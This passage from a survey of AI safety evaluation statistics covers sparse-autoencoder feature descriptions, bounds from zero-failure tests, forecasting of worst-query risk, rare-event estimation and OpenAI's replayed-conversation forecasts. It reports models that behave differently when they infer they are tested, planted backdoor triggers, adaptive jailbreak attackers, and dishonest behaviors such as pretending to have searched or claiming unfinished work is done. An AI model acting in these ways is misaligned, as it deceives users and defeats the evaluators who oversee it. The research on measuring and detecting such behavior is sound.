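Their experiment on artificial data, where they controlled sparsity and knew the true concepts, supports this explanation for JumpReLU SAEs, because dominant features matched single concepts less well in all 15 of them. The support is much weaker for Gated SAEs, where the deficit was significant in only 3 of 15. Gated SAEs may really be less affected.

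The ranking test could disadvantage dominant features. Based on the appendix, the high and medium passages seem to come from neighboring places near the top of each feature's list. For a feature that fires thousands of times, those passages would have almost the same activation and be hard to order. But Zhang and Wang still found a deficit when they compared features with similar firing rates, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The deficit also remained with longer descriptions and other language models.

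### Near-duplicates among dominant features

Dominant features also tend to have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, meaning they add nearly the same thing to the model's activity. In the median SAE, a feature in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

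Features with similar effects can fire in different places. In one SAE, a feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activity usually made the same word, "aim", more likely. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Each feature may get a good description that leaves out the effect they share.

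Sharding also changes the weights. A feature sharded in two counts twice in a uniform average, as a category split in two would, but only once when features are weighted by their share of activation.

The redundancy figure leaves out features that never fired in a sample of about 12,000 tokens. Excluding dead features makes sense, because some still point in nearly their random starting directions and can resemble each other for no meaningful reason. But a sample this small also excludes some live features. A feature that fires 2,760 times in 60.8 million tokens, like the median failure in the study by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, would have a 57% chance of never firing in it.

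### Stable averages of unstable scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when researchers repeat the evaluation in a slightly different way. They changed the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the description, using SAEs for two language models.

Average scores often changed little. For Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, although the mean simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Individual features' scores were less stable. With a new random draw from the same text, lasting differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores for Pythia-160M and 7% for the larger Apertus-8B. For simulation scores, the share was indistinguishable from zero.

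Averaging explains how both can be true. If chance moves a single feature's score by 0.16, it moves the mean of 250 features by only about 0.01. Rankings of individual features don't benefit from this averaging. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections of ten from 250 would, which is fewer than one shared feature on average.

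Features that are all about equally easy to describe would also change rank easily, so low reliability does not prove that the scores are pure noise. Either way, a researcher who picks the top ten features for closer study is mostly picking features that scored high by luck. This problem affects the comparison by Zhang and Wang less, because it averages thousands of features and applies the same procedure to every quarter. It affects a weighted average more as the weight concentrates on fewer features.

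### Features that never receive a score

The text used for testing also determines which features can be scored. Van der Ben and colleagues looked for examples that activate 300 candidate features for Pythia-160M. They found at least one for 258 features in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but for only 215 in Wikipedia. Requiring ten examples per feature removed 51% of the features for Apertus-8B.

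Zhang and Wang set a stricter limit, testing only features that fired in at least 80 sequences. Their typical scan covered 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens each, so a feature had to fire in at least 5% of them. The median failure found by De Schamphelaere and colleagues fires about once in 22,000 tokens and would appear in roughly one sequence of such a scan. Even the least dominant quarter of Zhang and Wang's features is therefore fairly common, and their finding that less dominant features get better descriptions cannot be extended to rare ones.

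Refusals can also remove features from the score. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to describe features based on the generated texts, it refused most often for rare ones. Only 97 of the 128 features in the rarest quarter received a score, while all 128 did when the explainer read real passages. Counting refusals as chance-level results lowered the overall score for generated texts from 68% to 66%.

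### Typical computation and rare dangers

Weighting features by their share of activation makes the most sense for describing what a model does on ordinary text. An explanation that gets a feature with 20% of the activation wrong misdescribes more of the computation than one that gets a tiny feature wrong. Weighting by firing rate is worse because it gives a faint feature that fires constantly more weight than a strong one that fires occasionally. But a feature with a large share of activation may still have little effect on the model's answer, and researchers can measure that effect only by changing the feature and observing how the answer changes.

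Weighting features by their share of the activation is close to useless for finding a dangerous feature that is rarely active. If a feature fires once in a million tokens and supplies 30% of the activation when it does, its mean share is 0.00003%. Equal weighting among 131,000 features gives it 0.0008%, about 25 times as much, but still far too little to affect an average. The worst-case score does not help either, because with this many features some will always fail completely.

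A search needs a different measure, the fraction of known rare features that the method finds, reported separately for each kind. Ordinary text may activate too few of these features. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens has a 97% chance of never appearing in a collection of 320,000 tokens, the size that van der Ben and colleagues used.

Researchers can instead plant a known target and look for it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 48 backdoors, small changes that make a model produce certain words after a secret trigger. The trigger was an ordinary word, such as "Norway", in 32 of them and a three-digit code in the other 16. They gave their trained model the direction that detects each trigger and had it generate text. It named the word triggers in 69% of samples and the codes in none.

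The 69% is an upper limit, because each direction can be read in two opposite ways and the researchers kept the reading that better matched the known trigger. Pooling both readings gives 35%. Using the higher figure, an unweighted average over all 48 backdoors would be 46%, hiding the complete failure on codes. That failure fits the earlier results, in which features for formatted numbers were among the hardest to activate. Codes are rare in ordinary text, but that doesn't justify giving them little weight, because someone hiding a backdoor could deliberately choose one as the trigger.

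## Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A failure that occurs on one query in 100,000 will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 queries, but it will occur about 100 times in ten million uses. Changing the weights cannot reveal it, because the test contains no instance of it to weight. Evaluators can still calculate how common unseen failures might be. They can also measure how close each test query came to failing, and use the closest ones to estimate what a larger sample would contain.

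### What zero failures show

If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of queries, it passes $m$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^m$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^m = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

The approximation $3/m$ works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. It gives a slightly higher, and so more cautious, bound than the exact calculation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives exact bounds of 13.9% for no failures in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54, compared with 15% and 5.6% from $3/m$.

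After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering it to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million tests without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proves that, for a system that never fails, even the best possible procedure needs almost as many tests as fixing the number in advance.

Unsafe systems can also pass by luck. System A in the opening section fails on 0.193% of requests, so it has a 14% chance of passing a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests. In ten million uses after that, it would fail about 19,300 times.

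The bound applies only to the average failure rate over the mix of queries in the test. If a dangerous kind of request makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random test of 1,000 queries contains about one such request, and passing it shows only that the failure rate on such requests is below 95%. Lowering that bound to 0.3% takes 1,000 such requests, or about a million random ones.

Published results of zero often omit the information this calculation needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from AI developers. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, so it can bound the failure rate only on that task. Anthropic counted tasks, and its model had 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. A 0% reported without a count gives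 no bound, and it may be a small number rounded down.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts one policy for the tests. Every result then depends on that policy, which limits how much evaluators can learn from any combination of tests.

### Elicitation probability and three summaries of risk

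A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a query that nearly produced a harmful answer and one that never could. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led project, separates the two by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behavior in question. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but a single trial would almost certainly record a pass.

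Jones and colleagues summarize the elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of $n$ queries in three ways. Worst-query risk is the largest of them. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 10%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Suppose that every query to model C has an elicitation probability of 0.001%. For model D, one query in 50,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest have zero. Both average 0.001%, but their summaries over 100,000 random queries differ:

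| Summary | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 50% in most deployments, 0% in the other 14% |
| Behavior frequency (threshold 10%) | 0 | 0.002% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% on average |

If $n$ queries are independent random draws and each gets one answer, the expected aggregate risk is $1-(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the average elicitation probability. The aggregate risks match because this value doesn't depend on how the risk is spread over queries.

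It makes a large difference to anyone who can choose or repeat a query. Someone who finds one of D's bad queries gets a harmful answer about half the times they try it, but would need about 69,000 tries with C for an even chance of getting one. A developer could block D's bad queries, but C has no queries worth blocking.

### The straight line through the ten highest scores

To forecast worst-query risk in a deployment of $n$ queries, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. They first convert each probability to a score:

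$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

This puts very small and fairly large probabilities on a convenient scale. A probability of 0.001% has a score of −2.44, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the method assumes that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the forecast, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$.

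The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends toward one of three shapes. The upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape by analogy with training language models, since drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization. In training, the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but only data can show whether it fits.

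They fit it to the ten highest-scoring test queries. In a test of 1,000, these cover the range from about one query in 100 to one in 1,000. Suppose the scores there rise by 0.4 for each tenfold increase in rarity:

| Share of queries above this level | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.44 | 0.001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.04 | 0.04% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% | forecast |
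| 1 in 100,000 | −1.24 | 3% | forecast |

The worst query in the test would produce a harmful answer about once in 2,200 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 32, or 3% of the time. The result depends on a slope estimated from only ten points. If scores rose by 0.3 per tenfold step from the same starting point at one in 1,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would be 1.4%, and if they rose by 0.5, it would be 5.8%.

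### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers divided these into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared their forecasts with what happened in the deployment sets. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so extrapolates from typical queries.

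The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten in either direction.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all settings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behavior frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Even if all of those were off by the full factor of ten, the remaining 28% would need an average error of about 3.4, a factor of 2,500, to produce the overall average. The method is usually fairly close but occasionally useless, and nothing in the forecast itself shows which it is. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

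The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate, 86% within a factor of ten. That figure is for forecasting 90,000 queries from 900, whereas the 72% pools all settings, including tests of only 100 queries. The average error falls from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Forecasts for 90,000 queries also had smaller errors than those for 10,000, which is odd because they extrapolate further. Each topic has 100,000 queries, enough for only one split of that size, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

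For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. By their own definition, the figure should be about 63%, because the worst of $n$ random queries exceeds the one-in-$n$ level with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$. The line therefore tends to overestimate the risk.

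*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces this to how the method places the test scores on the plot. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that. As a result, scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. Other ways of placing the points remove this bias but not the noise.

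A second experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, along with 100,000 system prompts, which are the standing instructions that developers give a model. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.06 with the line and 0.12 with the baseline. These errors are small partly because probabilities near 100% leave little room for large ones. Behavior frequency was harder to forecast, with errors of 1.05 with the line and 4.10 with the baseline.

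### Measuring very low probabilities

Most of the main experiment used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which a single pass through the model can calculate. But a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 real answers per query and checked them for a key term, though they could test only 10,000 queries per topic this way. The forecasts remained good, with an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the test would also be the worst in deployment.

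A random sample of n inputs cannot measure probabilities much below 1/n. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had already described the general problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property too rare to find by random sampling, given the model and an exact description of its inputs. They tested estimation methods on three small language models, using next words with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model.

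Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which overrepresents inputs likely to fail and then corrects for it. Suppose a kind of query makes up one in 100,000 uses, and the evaluator makes it half of a 1,000-query test. If 150 of those 500 queries fail, each failure gets a weight of (1/100,000) / (1/2) = 0.00002, and the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or three in a million. The result is a frequency-weighted average, even though the test's mix of queries is very different from the mix in actual use. With random sampling, the evaluator would need about 333,000 queries on average to find one failure.

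Importance sampling works only if the evaluator can find inputs that fail. Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often that activity would fall in the region that produces the rare output. One version splits each observed pattern of activity into two parts and combines every first part with every second, turning $n$ observations into $n^2$ artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

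Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches and with the scoring. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate because it assumes the two parts of the activity are independent, when they are only uncorrelated. The problem with the scoring was that Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not know.

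Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. It finds a level that a modest share of samples exceed, generates new samples above that level, and repeats. If 10% pass at each stage, four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. Whether this beat the recombination method depended on the cost of mistakes. Wu and Hilton's loss function,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. With losses of this kind, the recombination method could win because it errs on the high side. With roughly symmetric losses, the staged method was better in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third.

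Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to realistic harmful answers. They added a direction to the model's internal activity that made it less likely to refuse, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, though the method requires access to the model's weights.

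Their ordinary samples also show how much a single answer per query can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | In 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger Llama model looked safer than Qwen until about 1,000 samples per request, when the order reversed. But a language model judged the answers, and with this many samples even a tiny error rate matters. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

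Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict worst-query risk on unseen queries, with good results. This supports forecasting from real harm probabilities, but their task was easier than that of Jones and colleagues. Their unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as their test set, compared with 10 to 900 times for Jones and colleagues. Both sets also came from a random split of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so for nearly every unseen query, the test set contained other rewordings of the same request.

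### Rare kinds of query and bends in the tail

The line can fail even when test and deployment queries come from the same source. Model D shows why. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of its bad ones, and every elicitation probability in such a test is zero. If a kind of query has frequency $\varepsilon$, the chance that a test of $m$ queries misses it while a deployment of $n$ includes it is

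$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big].$$

This is 85% for D when $m$ = 1,000 and $n$ = 100,000. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can help if a model's behavior on common queries carries little information about its behavior on rare ones.

They found a similar failure with prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply to such a prompt begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues, by contrast, were mostly too high. Their queries for each topic all came from one model given one set of instructions, and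 were probably more alike than prompts from the public.

The forecast can also be too high when a score has a ceiling, because the fitted line continues past it. This happened with an automatic toxicity rating of WildChat conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum separate the total error into noise from fitting only a few points, the curvature of the tail, and the effect of missing a rare kind of query. The last two depend on the model, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

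Failures in simple arithmetic problems can be just as clustered. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school math problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. A test that omitted this fraction would make the model look far more reliable than it is. Because failures cluster, importance sampling, which concentrates on values that often cause failures, needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. With this method, the researchers could distinguish two models that both exceeded 99.9% accuracy on one problem but failed at rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

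Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score does not measure, so they recommend checking the result with separate measurements. In one check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

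### Different queries and adaptive attackers

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. A change that affects one query in a million barely alters those measures. In the password game, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled when testing used only the mildest type of prompt and deployment used the others.

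If scores above a high level are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test, an evaluator can allow for the difference by forecasting for $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$. With $\rho = 10$, the evaluator would forecast for one million queries to cover a deployment of 100,000. Like the tail average, this adjustment does not cover kinds of query that are absent from the test distribution.

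Rewording a harmful request can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, with no attempt to trick the tested models. For one hateful request, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. A forecast based on one style of wording may therefore not apply to users who write in another.

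Replaying real conversations gives a more realistic mix of queries, but observing rare failures still takes a very large sample. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead generate prompts by a fixed random procedure based on another model's vocabulary, and use a staged search like Parulekar and Liu's. They could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. The estimates changed substantially when a different model supplied the vocabulary, so the researchers treat them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

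An attacker who learns from each answer breaks the assumption more completely, because the number of queries no longer predicts how far into the tail the attacker will get. Random sampling needs about a million queries to find a one-in-a-million prompt, but a search that improves its prompt at every step may need far fewer. In the password game, 0.32% of the queries were prompts that an algorithm had optimized against the model. A test of 44 queries therefore had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Before the extra training, forecasts from such tests were usually too low.

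## OpenAI's two measurements: hard prompts and replayed conversations

OpenAI uses two tests to measure how often a new model breaks its content rules. One uses conversations chosen because they are difficult, and the other replays a random sample of real conversations, with the new model giving the answers. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers in 5.2% of the difficult conversations about sexual content. OpenAI also forecast that 0.07% of the model's answers in ordinary use would contain disallowed sexual content. The first figure is about 75 times the second, mainly because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with sex and few of the rest are difficult.

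### How OpenAI chooses the hard prompts

OpenAI's difficult set, called Production Benchmarks, is based on real conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers, sorted into categories such as hate and self-harm. OpenAI introduced it because its models were scoring so well on older tests that those tests could no longer show much progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic.

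Building a test from past failures gives each kind of request a weight that depends on an older model. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of traffic and the older model failed on a fraction $f_i$ of it, its share of the failures is

$$w_i = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}.$$

A kind of request that the older model always handled well gets no weight, however badly the new model handles it.

The two measurements can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose 100,000 messages include 1,000 explicit requests and 9,000 borderline ones. The older model fails on 4% of the explicit requests and 0.1% of the borderline ones, for a total of 49 failures. The new model fails on 3% and 0.4%, for a total of 66, so its failure rate in ordinary use is about a third higher. But 40 of the older model's 49 failures were on explicit requests, so a test with the same mix as those failures would be 82% explicit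 requests, and the failure rate on it would fall from 3.3% to 2.5%.

### Replaying conversations step by step

The second method is called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI included experimental estimates from it in the system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and published the research behind it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

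1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing account links and identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Have a language model label each reply for every behavior on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
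5. After release, label a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The result is an average weighted by frequency in real use. Because the unit is a message, someone who sends 100 messages counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one.

Williams and colleagues gave some conversations no weight, because they used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, employees, the coding tool Codex, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. People may prefer Temporary Chats for subjects they don't want on record, so the sample may contain too few sensitive conversations. Comparing forecasts with real replies cannot reveal this shortage, because the real replies come from traffic with the same exclusions.

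### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors, 11 involving disallowed content and 9 mostly involving dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Hard prompts existed for nine of the content categories. Over three releases, this gave 27 chances to compare how well each method predicted whether a rate would rise or fall:

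| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Replay correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Part of the difference in the top row comes from the hard prompts about extremism, which were a weak test. None of the four models failed any of them, so their scores tied, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Excluding extremism, predictions based on replay were correct in 9 of 10 cases, and those based on hard prompts in 7 of 10.

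Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate was 10 cases per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high.

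Williams and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a simple prediction that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer to the actual rate for 11 of 20 behaviors but no better overall. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, replay was closer for 8. However, a prediction of no change is bound to do badly on those, and a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviors they will be. The argument for replay is that it can predict a change, whereas the simple prediction always assumes there will be none.

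The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, with a first version before the release and a revised one after it. The other forecasts were retrospective.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. If the replay had reproduced them perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error.

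The validation does not test whether the labels are correct. The same language-model grader produced both the forecast and the real rate, so if it wrongly flags some harmless replies, the error will appear in both and they will still agree.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection used in the toxicity forecasts described earlier. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are fairly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024, but they cover only OpenAI's models, and the WildChat conversations were themselves with older OpenAI models.

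### The lowest rate that replay can detect

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The paper uses a different threshold, about one in 35,000, for discovering a new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find a new behavior if it appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. A behavior that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

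The one-in-200,000 figure probably applies to known behaviors, which a grader can count even when there are only one or two examples. Three of the four models had samples of about 200,000 conversations. A behavior with that frequency would appear in such a sample once on average, and not at all 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 600,000 conversations. Estimating the frequency of much rarer behaviors requires the kind of extrapolation described in the previous section.

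### GPT-5.6 Sol under both measurements

The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. It converts OpenAI's hard-prompt scores into failure rates and adds the forecast changes that OpenAI considered statistically significant. The mental health test uses long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers.

| Category | GPT-5.5, hard test | GPT-5.6 Sol, hard test | Significant forecast change in ordinary use |
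|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.6% | 5.2% | up, 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Mental health | 18.0% | 0.9% | down, 0.03% to 0.02% |
| Gore | 20.0% | 29.2% | none |
| Self-harm | 8.3% | 5.5% | none |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.2% | 2.7% | none |
| Extremism | 7.5% | 3.8% | none |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.0% | 6.6% | none |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 1.3% | 1.3% | none |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0% | 1.8% | none |

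Results for sexual content improved slightly on the hard prompts, but its forecast rate rose by 40%. Failures in mental health conversations fell by 95% on the hard prompts but by about 40% in the forecast. Gore was the only category in which OpenAI considered the GPT-5.6 models worse than earlier ones on the hard prompts, but its forecast rate did not change significantly.

The forecast rise in sexual content is uncertain. OpenAI called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 11 content categories, as in the validation study, about one would count as significant by chance even if nothing had changed. Replay also predicted the wrong direction for sexual content in all three releases in the study by Williams and colleagues, including one in which the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

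OpenAI has changed the simulation since then. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold. But because of the changes, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, so the current version has a short track record.

OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The hard-prompt table has no separate harassment figure to compare with this forecast, because OpenAI merged harassment with hate to remove overlaps. Harassment had been one of the weakest categories, with failure rates in the GPT-5.5 card of 29.4% for GPT-5.1, 19.0% for GPT-5.2 and 21.0% for GPT-5.4. But the merged scores for these three models are identical to their old scores for hate alone, so at least these scores seem to exclude the harassment conversations.

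The GPT-5.6 card also reports a worst-case score for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, as in the every-run score described for repeated prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran the test without the extra filters that protect the public product.

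### From a rate to a number of people

A tiny rate can still mean many cases. At the forecast rates, 100 million replies would include 8,600 harassment violations, 70,000 replies with disallowed sexual content (up from 50,000) and 20,000 bad replies about mental health (down from 30,000).

The forecasts cover one model and only text conversations from people who share their data, so multiplying them by all of ChatGPT's traffic would be wrong. They also count what the model writes before any filter blocks it, so fewer violations reach users than the forecasts count. Labeling errors matter too, because one false flag in every 10,000 replies would exceed the whole harassment count.

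For some categories, the number of people matters more than the number of replies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Measured by messages, the shares were 0.05% and 0.01%. Counting messages instead of people therefore cuts the first group's weight to a third and the second group's to a seventh.

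An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how well a model treats people in such a crisis. Williams and colleagues found that 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies were unsafe replies about self-harm or suicide. If 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI's 0.05% implies, the model would give unsafe replies to about 7% of them. The two figures come from different periods and use different definitions, so 7% is only a rough guide. But it is 2,000 times the overall rate and closer to what a person in crisis would want to know.

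### Whether models recognize a replay

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99–100% of those from conventional tests as evaluations. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

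This comparison shows an advantage over artificial tests, but not over the hard prompts. The conventional tests in the experiment did not include the Production Benchmarks, and OpenAI says its evaluations drawn from real traffic don't share the problem.

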